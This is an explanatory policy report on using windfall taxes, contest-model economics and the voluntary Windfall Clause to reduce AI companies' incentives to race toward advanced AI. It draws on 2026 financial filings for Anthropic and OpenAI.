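# Windfall taxes and other economic disincentives to racing toward advanced AI

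## Windfall profits, windfall taxes and the race to advanced AI

A windfall tax is an extra tax on profits above a set level. Governments have mostly used it to raise money from companies that suddenly grew rich because of a war or a jump in energy prices. It might also slow the race to build advanced AI. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, are competing to build AI systems that could do most of the work people now do, and each hopes for an enormous reward if it gets there first. The companies might have less reason to hurry if a government took a large part of that reward, or if they agreed to share it.

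A windfall tax that is excellent for raising revenue can be useless for slowing a race toward advanced AI, and vice versa. A finance ministry that wants revenue tries to design the tax so that companies invest exactly as they would have without it, because a company that stops investing soon has no profits to tax. But a tax meant to slow the race has to change what companies do.

### Profit, rent and windfall

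Profit is the revenue a company has left after paying its costs. Part of it only compensates investors for the use of their money and the risk they take, and economists call that part the normal return. Suppose a company invests $100 million for a year and makes a profit of $30 million. If its investors could have earned 8% elsewhere at the same risk, the first $8 million is the normal return, and they would not have invested for less. The other $22 million is economic rent, which is profit above the normal return. The company would have made the investment even without it.

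Rent can come from luck, from a patent, or from being the only seller of something everybody needs. "Windfall profit" is a looser term for an unusually large profit, and how large varies with who is using it. The Windfall Clause is a voluntary promise by an AI company to give away part of any extreme future profits. Its threshold is roughly 1% of gross world product (the total yearly output of the world economy), which is now more than $1 trillion a year.

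If the state puts a 50% windfall tax on profit above $8 million, the company pays $11 million and keeps $19 million, ignoring other taxes. Its marginal tax rate, the rate on the next dollar of profit, is 50%. Its average tax rate, total tax divided by total profit, is about 37%. The average rate matters most when a company is deciding whether to enter a business, and the marginal rate matters most when it is already in and deciding how much more to do.

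A weaker project that earned $9 million would pay $0.5 million under the same tax and keep $8.5 million, still more than investors could get elsewhere. So every project that was worth doing before the tax is still worth doing after it. Economists call such a tax neutral. It is neutral only if the threshold is in the right place. If the tax office set it at $4 million, the $9 million project would pay $2.5 million and keep $6.5 million, so it would not go ahead.

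The right place is hard to find with AI because many of the attempts may fail. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of ten laboratories and loses everything on nine of them. To earn 8% on the whole billion, the investor needs the tenth to pay back $1.08 billion, a profit of $980 million. The ten ventures together have then earned no rent, even though the Winner's profit looks like a windfall. A 50% tax on that profit above the normal return of $8 million would take $486 million and leave the investor with a heavy loss. The state could prevent this with a loss refund, a payment or credit by which it shares in losses as well as profits. Each failed laboratory fell $108 million short of a normal return, so the state would refund half of that, $54 million, for each of the nine, or $486 million in total. The state would then collect nothing on balance, as a tax on rent should when there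 is no rent.

### What racing means

In the debate about AI, racing means being less cautious in order to move faster, because a rival may win. A company can work fast without racing. It races when fear of a rival leads it to shorten its safety tests, release a system it would rather have held back, or overpay for compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models). Economists who model such contests use "the prize", written V, to mean everything of monetary value that the winner expects to gain.

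Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described this position to investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as saying that the core of the business plan is AI that improves AI, that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it, and that the company would slow development only if the whole industry did the same. Yet Anthropic also warned of "existential risks to society" in the same document, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. A company can therefore recognize the danger and still judge that it cannot slow down alone without losing to its rivals.

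Economists call this problem an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. The following example uses invented numbers to show how it works.

Suppose a laboratory worth $100 billion expects to earn an extra $10 billion by skipping six months of tests and reaching the market sooner. Skipping them raises the chance of an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage by two percentage points, an expected cost of $20 billion. But the laboratory cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion. That is less than the $10 billion it expects to gain, so it skips the tests, and everyone else bears the other $18 billion of expected loss. The $10 billion is not a clear gain to the world either, since much of it may come from customers who would otherwise have bought from a competitor, which now has a reason to skip its own tests.

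The textbook remedy is to charge the laboratory the missing $18 billion, so that it faces the full cost of its choice. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. A tax on profits instead shrinks the $10 billion the laboratory gains by skipping the tests. If the tax reduced only that gain, the rate would have to exceed 80% before the laboratory preferred to run the tests. But the laboratory is worth $100 billion because investors expect future profits from it, and the tax would probably cut those too. At a rate of 50%, the laboratory would then weigh $5 billion against $1 billion and still skip the tests. This is the neutrality that finance ministries prize, and it is the main obstacle for anyone hoping to slow a race.

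### Three aims that proposals mix up

People who want to tax AI have at least three different aims, and a tax that serves one can defeat another. The first is to raise revenue for general public spending. The second is to share the gains from AI with the public, not only shareholders, which depends on who ends up owning what as well as how much the treasury collects. The third is to slow AI development or steer it in a safer direction.

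In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 post for the Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel describe a conflict between the two effects of a tax on AI, slowing its adoption and raising money. A tax that sharply reduces the use of AI shrinks its own base, and one that raises substantial revenue probably does little to slow adoption. They see a windfall tax as the exception, and count it as an advantage that taxing a true windfall "leaves the investment behind it intact". Even so, they doubt that it would raise much soon, because today's tax system captures such windfalls poorly. They would rather tax capital income in general more heavily and have no special tax on AI.

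The stated aim of most current proposals is to raise revenue, usually with displaced workers in mind. According to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wants the money for health care, jobs and education, and an aide to Senator Ron Wyden describes a wage-security programme for people whose jobs AI has cut. Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens, the units of data that a model processes. Academic work often starts from the same worry. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defends a token tax as a way to protect government revenue and living standards as machines take over paid work.

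Another argument for taxes is that AI's gains should be shared. The law scholars whose plan became Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public AI fund write in the LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* that they want the public to be "owners with a voice" inside the largest AI companies. They also count on ample revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects AI to produce extreme inequality and thinks this justifies "a more robust tax policy", Roll Call reported.

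None of these plans has slowing the race to advanced AI as a stated purpose. The closest is the token tax, which Representative Sara Jacobs sponsors with Casar. She says it will fall on certain uses of AI "especially when they lead to job cuts", according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*. That might discourage companies from replacing workers, but it gives them no particular reason to test their models longer.

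Talk of slowing AI comes mostly from opponents of taxing it. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if the United States taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", by which he meant China. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes a tax on compute, says in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that supporters want to slow the rise of AI and to stop the tax base from shrinking. Some supporters may well want both, but they would have to choose, because by Gordon and Patel's argument a compute tax that slowed AI would protect the tax base less than they hoped.

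The best design for a tax also depends on its aim. In Brookings' *Future tax policy*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood advise governments to tax the final services that AI provides rather than productive investment in capital. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the analysis.) This is sensible advice for raising revenue without stunting growth, but it is the wrong approach for slowing a race, because it spares the investment in data centres and chips that developers use to compete. Korinek and Lockwood do allow that in the longer term it may become desirable to tax the resources that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) accumulates for itself.

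### The money in late 2026

Anthropic's prospectus and its November amendment gave outsiders their first detailed look at the accounts of a leading AI laboratory. The table draws on Nolan's report of the first filing and on a second article, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| Anthropic, 2026 | January to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17 billion |
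| Adjusted operating profit (leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable costs) | $1.6 billion | about $2.5 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's accounts show a profit on one line and a net loss of $104 billion on another for the same nine months. Most of the net loss is an accounting charge, recorded because Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares and these gained value as the company did. The business looks healthy in cash terms. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it took in $3.9 billion from its operations in the first half and spent less than $0.5 billion on equipment.

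None of these rows shows much that a windfall tax could capture. Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.3 billion over nine months. Even its adjusted profit, the most favorable figure, was only about $4 billion, or $5 billion to $6 billion a year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion. A normal return of 8% on that would be about $11 billion a year, and a venture this risky surely needs more. The comparison is rough because much of the money arrived only in May, but there is no sign of economic rent yet.

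OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is further from profit. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter, but the Wall Street Journal judged that the company "remains far off from profitability" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion, from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent about two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

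Investors have nonetheless valued both companies very highly. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). Later that month Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (AP, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, and the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), which implies a value of about $1.75 trillion. Investors therefore valued the two companies at about $3 trillion in total, almost all of it for profits that neither has yet made.

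The race helps to explain the gap, because companies in it spend much of what they hope to win in advance. Nolan reported that Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on compute bought at short notice, which costs it significantly more than compute under long contracts, and that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by $600 million. To secure cheaper capacity, it has committed to spending about $895 billion, more than thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion in infrastructure contracts that Tully counted in the October filing.

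A tax on profits may therefore collect little during the race, and a lot only after someone wins it, if anyone does. That makes it nearly useless to a treasury that needs money for displaced workers in 2027. The delay matters less if the goal is to slow the race, because companies decide what to spend today based on the profits they expect later. A tax that raises nothing for years could still discourage that spending, provided companies believe it will be in force when the profits arrive.

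Governments and companies have several other options. Governments can tax windfall profits when they arrive. Companies can promise in advance to share those profits with the public or with one another. Governments can also take company shares, which have a market price today even though the windfall profits do not yet exist. They can tax the inputs to the race, especially compute, to make every step more expensive. They can also use liability, compulsory insurance or deposits to charge companies for the risks they impose on other people.

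## How a tax on the prize changes spending in a race

A company in a race weighs what it spends against what it might win, so a tax on the winnings can make it spend less, depending largely on how the tax treats costs. In the simplest economic model of a race, a 50% tax can halve spending, leave it unchanged or even raise it.

### The contest model

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced the standard version of this model in 1980 to study lobbying. In it, rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a prize, one wins it, and none gets its money back. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends $30 billion and its only rival spends $10 billion, its chance is 75%.

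If two companies compete for a prize V of 100 and each spends x, one more dollar raises a company's chance of winning by 1/(4x), so that dollar is worth V/(4x) to the company. Each company spends until its last dollar returns exactly a dollar, which happens when x = V/4, or 25. For n equal rivals, the same reasoning gives spending of V(n−1)/n² each, a formula that Corchón derives in a more general form in *The theory of contests*. Total spending is V(n−1)/n, which approaches the full value of the prize as the number of rivals grows. Two rivals spend 50 in total, five spend 80 and ten spend 90.

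Much of this spending gives neither company an advantage. If both cut their spending from 25 to 12.5, each would still have an even chance of winning. But if only one made the cut, its chance would fall to one in three.

Unlike lobbying, which produces nothing useful, research at least brings a technology sooner. So in the late 1970s economists used models of patent races to ask whether rivals overspend on research too. In the model in *Market structure and innovation* (Loury 1979), each company makes one investment at the start, and the first to finish takes the prize. Finishing dates are random, but a larger investment makes a company's date earlier on average. Loury found that each company invests more than is best for society, because it counts its own better chance of winning and ignores the matching loss to its rivals. He also found that too many companies enter the race if entry is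 open to anyone.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one of Loury's assumptions by having companies pay part of their costs continuously until one wins. With this change, more rivals made each company spend more, whereas in Loury's model they made each spend less. Companies still overspent. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research can push innovation past the socially best level. Some duplication is worth paying for because several attempts are more likely to succeed than one, but the model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* suggests that competing companies may duplicate too much.

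None of this work dealt with dangerous technology. Its case for restraint was that racing wastes money and effort, which applies to AI regardless of any safety concerns.

### Four versions of the same race

The same reasoning about the last dollar shows how a tax affects this race. The figures below were calculated for this report from the contest model, not taken from a published study, and assume two rivals, a prize of 100 and a tax rate t of 50%.

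If the tax takes half of the prize of 100 and the companies can't deduct what they spent, they are in effect competing for 50. Each spends a quarter of that, 12.5, which is half of what it would spend without the tax.

If both companies can deduct their costs and the state pays a full loss refund, the loser gets back half of what it spent. An extra dollar of spending then costs a company only 50 cents, whether it wins or loses, but it also buys a chance at only half the prize. Since the cost and the benefit have both halved, each company spends 25, as it did before the tax.

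A windfall tax without a loss refund falls between these two. The winner can deduct its costs, but the loser has no profit to deduct them from. A company with an even chance of winning gets 50 cents back on each dollar half the time, so an extra dollar costs it 75 cents on average. If it wins, it receives the after-tax prize of 50 plus a deduction worth x/2. It stops increasing its spending when the expected gain from another dollar equals that cost, or (50 + x/2)/(4x) = 0.75. This gives x = 20, so the 50% tax cuts spending by only a fifth.

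| Two rivals, prize of 100 | Each company spends | State collects | Each company expects to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 50% tax, no deductions | 12.5 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 50% tax, only the winner deducts | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 50% tax, full loss refund | 25 | 25 | 12.5 |

The last column shows that the companies do as well with no deductions as with a full refund, although the state collects twice as much. Without deductions, each company spends less, but so does its rival, so their chances stay even. The extra revenue is money the companies would otherwise have spent cancelling out each other's efforts. Glazer and Konrad (1999), in *Taxation of rent-seeking activities*, analysed taxes on both profits and spending in contests like this one. They identified the conditions under which a tax raises money without reducing the companies' profits, and those under which it fails to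 reduce their effort.

A deduction that only the winner can use matters less as more companies join the race, because each is less likely to win. The same 50% tax therefore cuts spending by 20% when two companies compete, 31% when three do and 45% when ten do.

A windfall tax on total profit also favors companies that have other profitable businesses. Google can deduct AI losses from its search advertising profits, which would give it nearly a full loss refund, while a laboratory with no other business would not have that advantage. If one company of each kind competes for the prize of 100, the company with other profits spends 24.5, almost as much as without the tax, while the stand-alone laboratory's spending drops to 18.5. The bigger company's chance of winning rises from 50% to 57%. To avoid this, a government would have to tax AI profits separately and bar companies from deducting AI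 losses from other profits.

### Why the recommended tax leaves the race alone

Most public finance economists would prefer the tax in the last row of the table, whose appeal E. Cary Brown explained in 1948. Suppose a company spends $100 million and gets back $120 million a year later. Under a 50% tax on cash flow, it deducts the $100 million immediately, which saves it $50 million in tax. Its own outlay is therefore $50 million, and the state has in effect bought half of the project at cost. When the $120 million arrives, the company pays $60 million in tax and keeps $60 million. It has earned 20% on its own money, exactly as it would have with no tax.

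Evsey Domar and Richard Musgrave made a related point about risk in 1944. If the state takes half of any gain and covers half of any loss, an investor who stood to win or lose $10 million now stands to win or lose $5 million. An investor who was comfortable with the original risk can restore it by doubling the stake. A tax that shares losses at the same rate as gains may therefore encourage people to take bigger risks. Norway taxes its oil companies on broadly these principles.

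In the contest model, neutrality holds because multiplying a player's whole payoff by a constant does not change its best choice, a rule that Corchón calls well known. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the same rule in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their model of AI safety, a factor common to the winner's and the losers' payoffs does not affect behaviour.

A tax meant to slow a race should leave out loss refunds and immediate deductions. Refunds could even speed up a race between companies that are short of cash. A laboratory with $10 billion could buy $20 billion of compute if the treasury promptly refunded half the cost.

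A tax with full refunds may still discourage companies from joining the race. Corchón extends the model by letting each potential rival choose between the contest and some other business. If the other business would earn 4, the prize of 100 attracts five rivals, each of which spends 16 and expects to gain 4. A 50% tax with full refunds, charged only on the contest, would leave each of the five with 2, so only three stay in the new equilibrium. Each then spends 22.2 instead of 16, but total spending falls from 80 to 66.7. The tax probably discourages newcomers more than companies that have already built their laboratories and signed their contracts.

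### Rewards that no tax can reach

The winner of a race to advanced AI would gain more than money. It might gain control over how the technology develops, a place in history, or the satisfaction of having kept it out of worse hands. Governments could have even more at stake. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that the winner will dominate its rivals militarily and geopolitically as well as economically.

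The money value of all this, W, is part of the reward, but a tax on profits cannot reduce it. If companies cannot deduct their costs, spending depends on (1−t)V + W. With V and W both at 100, two rivals each spend 50 without a tax and 37.5 with a 50% tax, a cut of a quarter. Even a 100% tax would only halve their spending.

Deductions now make the tax counterproductive, because the state shares the cost of pursuing W but gets no share of W. With full loss refunds, each company would spend 75, which is 50% more than with no tax. The winner would pay 12.5 in tax on its profit of 25, the loser would collect a refund of 37.5, and the treasury would lose 25. A tax that only the winner can deduct from also raises spending, from 50 to 60. With two companies competing, this happens whenever W is more than a third of V, and with three, W has to be more than four fifths of V.

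Nobody knows how large W is, and it surely differs between a founder, a pension fund and a government. This uncertainty is a reason to be wary of deductions, which weaken the tax if W is small and turn it into a subsidy if W is large.

### What investors will pay for

Founders may want control and prestige, but they mostly spend investors' money, and investors mainly want V. An investor who thinks a laboratory has a 5% chance of winning a $2 trillion prize will put in at most $100 billion, before accounting for interest and any risk premium. A 50% tax on the prize lowers that maximum to $50 billion.

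Letting the winner deduct its costs raises this limit only to about $51 billion, since the laboratory has a 95% chance of never using the deduction. A full loss refund restores the limit to $100 billion, because investors know that the treasury will return half of the money spent if the laboratory fails.

Investors can therefore hold back a company whose founders would ignore the tax. The next table keeps V and W at 100 and compares companies that can spend any amount with companies whose investors must at least break even on V. Its figures are again new calculations from the same model.

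| Two rivals, V = 100 and W = 100 | Each spends if money is no obstacle | Each spends if investors must break even |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50 | 50 |
| 50% tax, no deductions | 37.5 | 25 |
| 50% tax, only the winner deducts | 60 | 33 |
| 50% tax, full loss refund | 75 | 50 |

With no deductions, investors have an even chance of an after-tax prize of 50, so they will put in at most 25, whatever the founders want. The tax halves spending even though it applies to only half of the total reward. The refund also reverses this effect, returning spending to 50.

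Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion for roughly 5% of the company. If a credible tax had halved the value of its shares, the same stake would have brought in about $41 billion. Anthropic could still have raised the full amount, but its existing owners would have had to give up about 11% of the company instead of 5%. The effect would be smaller if the tax applied only above a very high threshold, because much of what investors are paying for may lie below it.

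Some spending is also not subject to this pressure. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its infrastructure contracts, so a tax announced now would mainly affect the next round of contracts. Google can pay for much of its AI work from existing profits, without having to persuade new investors.

### Whether a smaller budget is a safer one

The contest model has only one kind of spending, but real laboratories spend on both speed and safety. A laboratory short of money might cut its safety tests first.

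*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race toward artificial general intelligence. In the model, giving every company more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of companies. Extra resources raise the risk in a crowded race, where companies keep going although winning has a negative expected value, and lower it when there are few enough companies that winning has a positive expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources" and described an alternative that combines limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain.

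This is a serious objection to relying on investors to slow the race, because they would do so by leaving laboratories with less money. There are few leading American laboratories, so they could be in the range where less money means more danger. Restraint may also become harder to sustain if safety research slows. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose at each moment how fast to develop, and in that model faster progress on safety makes them more likely to pace themselves.

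A smaller prize, unlike a smaller budget, reduces the reason to put speed ahead of safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the clearest estimate of how much this might matter. In the model, three laboratories each choose what share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. Each has a business that keeps its value whether or not it wins, and a chance at a prize worth three times as much. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys everything all three own. Gan sets the model up so that the laboratories spend 50% of their compute on this research and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

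Gan then shrinks the prize from half of the industry's total value to a quarter, which cuts it by two thirds relative to the rest of that value. The laboratories reduce research to 8.4% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 48.7%. Gan does not discuss taxes, but a two-thirds tax on the prize alone would have the same effect in the model. By the same equations, a 50% tax would reduce research to between 11% and 25% of compute, and the risk to between 53% and 66%.

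When the prize is reduced, the laboratories in Gan's model own the same chips but use more of them to serve customers, so their total spending does not fall. If a regulator instead made each laboratory raise safety from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk would fall to 53.6%, but the laboratories would respond by raising research to 75% of their compute. Reducing the prize avoids this response because it gives the laboratories less reason to hurry.

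The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% risk from a published scenario and assumes how the industry's value divides between the prize and everything else. The effect of a smaller prize depends heavily on the starting risk. Removing the contest for the prize altogether would lower a 75% risk to 12%, a fall of 63 percentage points, but would lower a 25% risk by only about 15 points. Much of the problem in the 25% case is that each laboratory ignores the harm its speed does to the others, and a smaller prize does not change that.

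The effect of a tax depends partly on what it exempts. If it took half of everything in Gan's model, including the value that each laboratory keeps when it loses, the laboratories' choices would not change, because every payoff would shrink in proportion. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a result with the same implication using a different model, in which two companies advance a technology and the risk of disaster grows as they do. Under full transparency, they will go no further than the point where the percentage gain in profit from advancing a little more no longer exceeds the risk of disaster.

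A flat tax does not change percentage gains. If going further would raise a company's profit from 100 to 110, a 50% tax makes that a rise from 50 to 55, which is still 10%. But if the tax applies only to profit above 80, after-tax profit rises from 90 to 95, or 5.6%, so the company has reason to stop sooner.

An exemption can strengthen a tax meant to slow a race, even though a deduction for costs weakens it. The exemption protects income that a company would have without winning, so the tax falls on the extra income from winning. A deduction grows with every dollar the company spends on the race. A finance ministry would usually set the exemption at the normal return on the company's investment, but that exemption would also grow with spending, so an exemption meant to slow a race should be a fixed amount.

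Even a well-designed tax on the prize would be an imprecise way to improve safety. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Pigouvian tax should vary with the harm done. Under a tax on the prize, a careful winner and a reckless one with the same profit would owe the same amount. The paper also warns that taxes on AI could reduce research investment and weaken a country against its foreign competitors. Reducing investment is the purpose of a tax meant to slow the race, but weakening a country against its competitors could defeat that purpose.

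## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme profits

A company can reduce its own reward for winning the AI race by promising in advance to give part of it away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and the EA Forum's reference entry *Windfall Clause* credits him with the idea. In his example, a company would keep its profits up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share everything above it with all of humanity. He thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing because it was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

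O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, turned the suggestion into a draft policy at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In their version an AI company signs a contract with a separate body, the distributor, which would receive the money and spend it for the general good. They wanted to help people who lose their jobs to AI, limit inequality, steady society during the change and encourage companies to develop AI responsibly. Slowing the race was not one of their stated aims. (O'Keefe worked at OpenAI when the report appeared, and OpenAI was among its funders.)

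### The payment schedule

O'Keefe and colleagues set six requirements for the formula that decides what a company owes:

- Transparency: outsiders can easily check whether the company has paid what it owes.
- Scale-sensitivity: the thresholds rise with the world economy, so that growth alone does not turn an ordinary profit into a windfall.
- Adequacy: the payments are large enough to make a difference to the problems that motivate the clause.
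- Pre-windfall commitment: the company owes small amounts well before it earns a windfall. This tests the arrangements while little is at stake, and gives a court evidence that the company meant to be bound.
- Incentive alignment: the company always keeps more if it earns more, so it has no reason to hold its profits down.
- Competitiveness: the company can still compete with rivals that have not signed.

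A finance ministry would approve of the last two, under which a company should keep earning and investing much as it did before signing.

The table shows the rates that O'Keefe and colleagues chose to illustrate these requirements. The dollar amounts and the last column are new calculations, based on the International Monetary Fund's estimate of about $117 trillion for gross world product in 2025.

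| Annual profit as a share of gross world product | In 2025 dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket | Share of total profit owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $117 billion | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $117 billion to $1.17 trillion | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.17 trillion to $11.7 trillion | 20% | 18% |
| Above 10% | Above $11.7 trillion | 50% | 47% |

A company whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% of the rest. That adds up to 0.209% of gross world product, or about a tenth of the company's profit. In 2025, the company would have given away about $245 billion of its $2.34 trillion profit.

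O'Keefe and colleagues also work through a case set in 2060, when they expect gross world product to be $268 trillion in 2010 dollars. A company that makes $5 trillion in profit pays nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion. The total is $488.12 billion, again about a tenth of its profit.

"The Windfall Clause" identifies only one company that would already owe something, the Saudi state oil company Aramco. Its profit of $111 billion in 2018 was 0.129% of gross world product. Apple came second with about 0.06%.

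Nvidia and Alphabet, Google's parent, have since passed the first threshold. Nvidia made about $141 billion before tax in the year to January 2026, or 0.12% of gross world product, and would owe about $240 million. Alphabet made about $159 billion in 2025, or 0.14%, and would owe about $420 million. That is about 0.3% of Alphabet's profit, less than the roughly 1% that O'Keefe and colleagues say a Fortune 500 company usually gives. Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold before the 20% rate applied.

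The clause counts profit before tax, but the 2018 profits that O'Keefe and colleagues give for Aramco and Apple are after tax, so a comparison with them should use after-tax profits too. Nvidia made about $120 billion after tax and Alphabet about $132 billion, so both would still be over the threshold, though Nvidia only just.

Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing because they are still making operating losses. So far the company that sells them chips has earned far more from the race than they have, but a clause that only AI laboratories signed would not cover its profits.

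### Why directors may sign

Directors of an American company must act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could prompt a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware law, since many large American companies are incorporated there. Delaware lets companies give to charity, even for a benefit as vague as goodwill. Its courts also apply the business judgment rule, under which judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a personal stake.

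The gift must also be reasonable in size. Delaware courts take guidance from federal tax law, which lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of their taxable income, but they don't treat that figure as a strict limit. In the one Delaware case on this question, the court allowed a company's gift to a museum over shareholders' objections. The two sides' estimates of the gift's value ranged from 7% to 17% of the company's net income.

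A company that paid half of its top slice of profit to charity could far exceed that range. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the promise to stock options. In 2005 Facebook, which investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for the head of a $100 million company, but the options were worth little when Facebook granted them.

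Shareholders would also have little time to object. O'Keefe and colleagues expect Delaware courts to allow about three years from the signing, even if the first large payment falls due decades later. They also think a court would be very unlikely to block payments that late, since this would deprive an innocent distributor of its contractual rights. Signing seems safe for directors in England too, since *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a post by a law student, concludes that it would not breach their duties.

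The Delaware argument depends on signing early, because the promise becomes harder to defend once a windfall looks likely. Anthropic and OpenAI may have more freedom than most companies to make such a promise, because both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests.

### What the promise costs and what it changes

To show how little a company would give up by signing, O'Keefe and colleagues return to the 2060 case. They suppose that a company in 2019 has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward, and would then owe $488.12 billion a year forever. They calculate that those payments, discounted at 10% a year, are worth $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiplying by the 1% chance gives an expected cost of $649 million.

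Their formula multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, which discounts slightly more than the usual method of dividing by 1.1 for a 10% rate. The usual method gives about $1.1 billion. Either way, the promise is cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that $649 million is only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015 alone, and it covers every payment the company would ever make.

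But the promise shrinks the prize only by as much as it costs the company. If signing costs almost nothing, the company keeps almost all of its reason to race.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a related objection, that the clause cannot be both cheap for companies and valuable to the public. They reply that some benefits, such as calming public fears, arrive even if no company ever earns a windfall, and that shareholders discount distant payments heavily, while the public should not discount many of the benefits in the same way. This is a good answer for someone who wants to share the gains from AI, but it doesn't help to slow a race, because what a company spends today depends on its own discount rate.

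The promise becomes more expensive as a windfall gets closer. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of earning 2% of today's gross world product every year from 2036. At a 10% discount rate, the expected profits are worth about $1 trillion today, and the clause would take about $100 billion of that. A company that signed in 2019, when the promise cost less than $1 billion, would now be giving up as much as the largest share sales in history raise.

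The forum writer Larks, a former equity analyst, debated the report with O'Keefe under *FHI Report* (O'Keefe, 2020), the post that announced it. Larks warned that a company might sign while the cost is low and then "see their incentives dramatically curtailed later". For anyone trying to slow a race, that would be the clause's main attraction, because a company could accept the limit while it cost little, and the limit would constrain it more as extreme profits came within reach.

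In some ways the clause is better suited to discouraging a race than an ordinary profits tax. Its exemption is a fixed share of the world economy, so a company can't enlarge it by spending more on the race. The amount owed is also calculated on each year's profit separately, so most of what a company spent before the windfall would not reduce what it owes afterwards.

However, the rates are too low to do much. At profits of 2% of gross world product, the pledged share, k, is about 10%. In the contest model from the previous section, two companies that signed would cut their spending by about a tenth, or by a twentieth if the winner's other rewards were worth as much as its profits. The large fall in risk that Gan found came from cutting the prize by two thirds, but this schedule never takes more than half.

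O'Keefe and colleagues chose low rates and high thresholds partly to protect innovation. They argue that the clause should not seriously affect a company's incentives, because it applies only to profits so improbable that they make up very little of the company's present value. They also say that less innovation might be acceptable where the harms of innovation fall on the public.

Larks objected that being very profitable does not in itself harm anyone, so a charge on profits is a poor way to make companies pay for harm. A project that returned 20% would return only 5% after a 25% tax and a 50% clause, probably too little to be worth doing. O'Keefe conceded that the clause would discourage innovation to some extent, and compared it to a fuel tax that pays for roads. Fuel use is only a rough measure of road wear, but the two are correlated, and O'Keefe expects windfalls and dangers from AI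 to be correlated as well.

### Ways out of the contract

The clause costs little at first and a great deal later, so the winner would have a strong reason to escape it. O'Keefe and colleagues address some of the more obvious ways to do so. If a company moved its profits to a subsidiary, the contract could bind the parent company and count the whole group's profits. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because the sum owed under the clause would be a debt, and a company may pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

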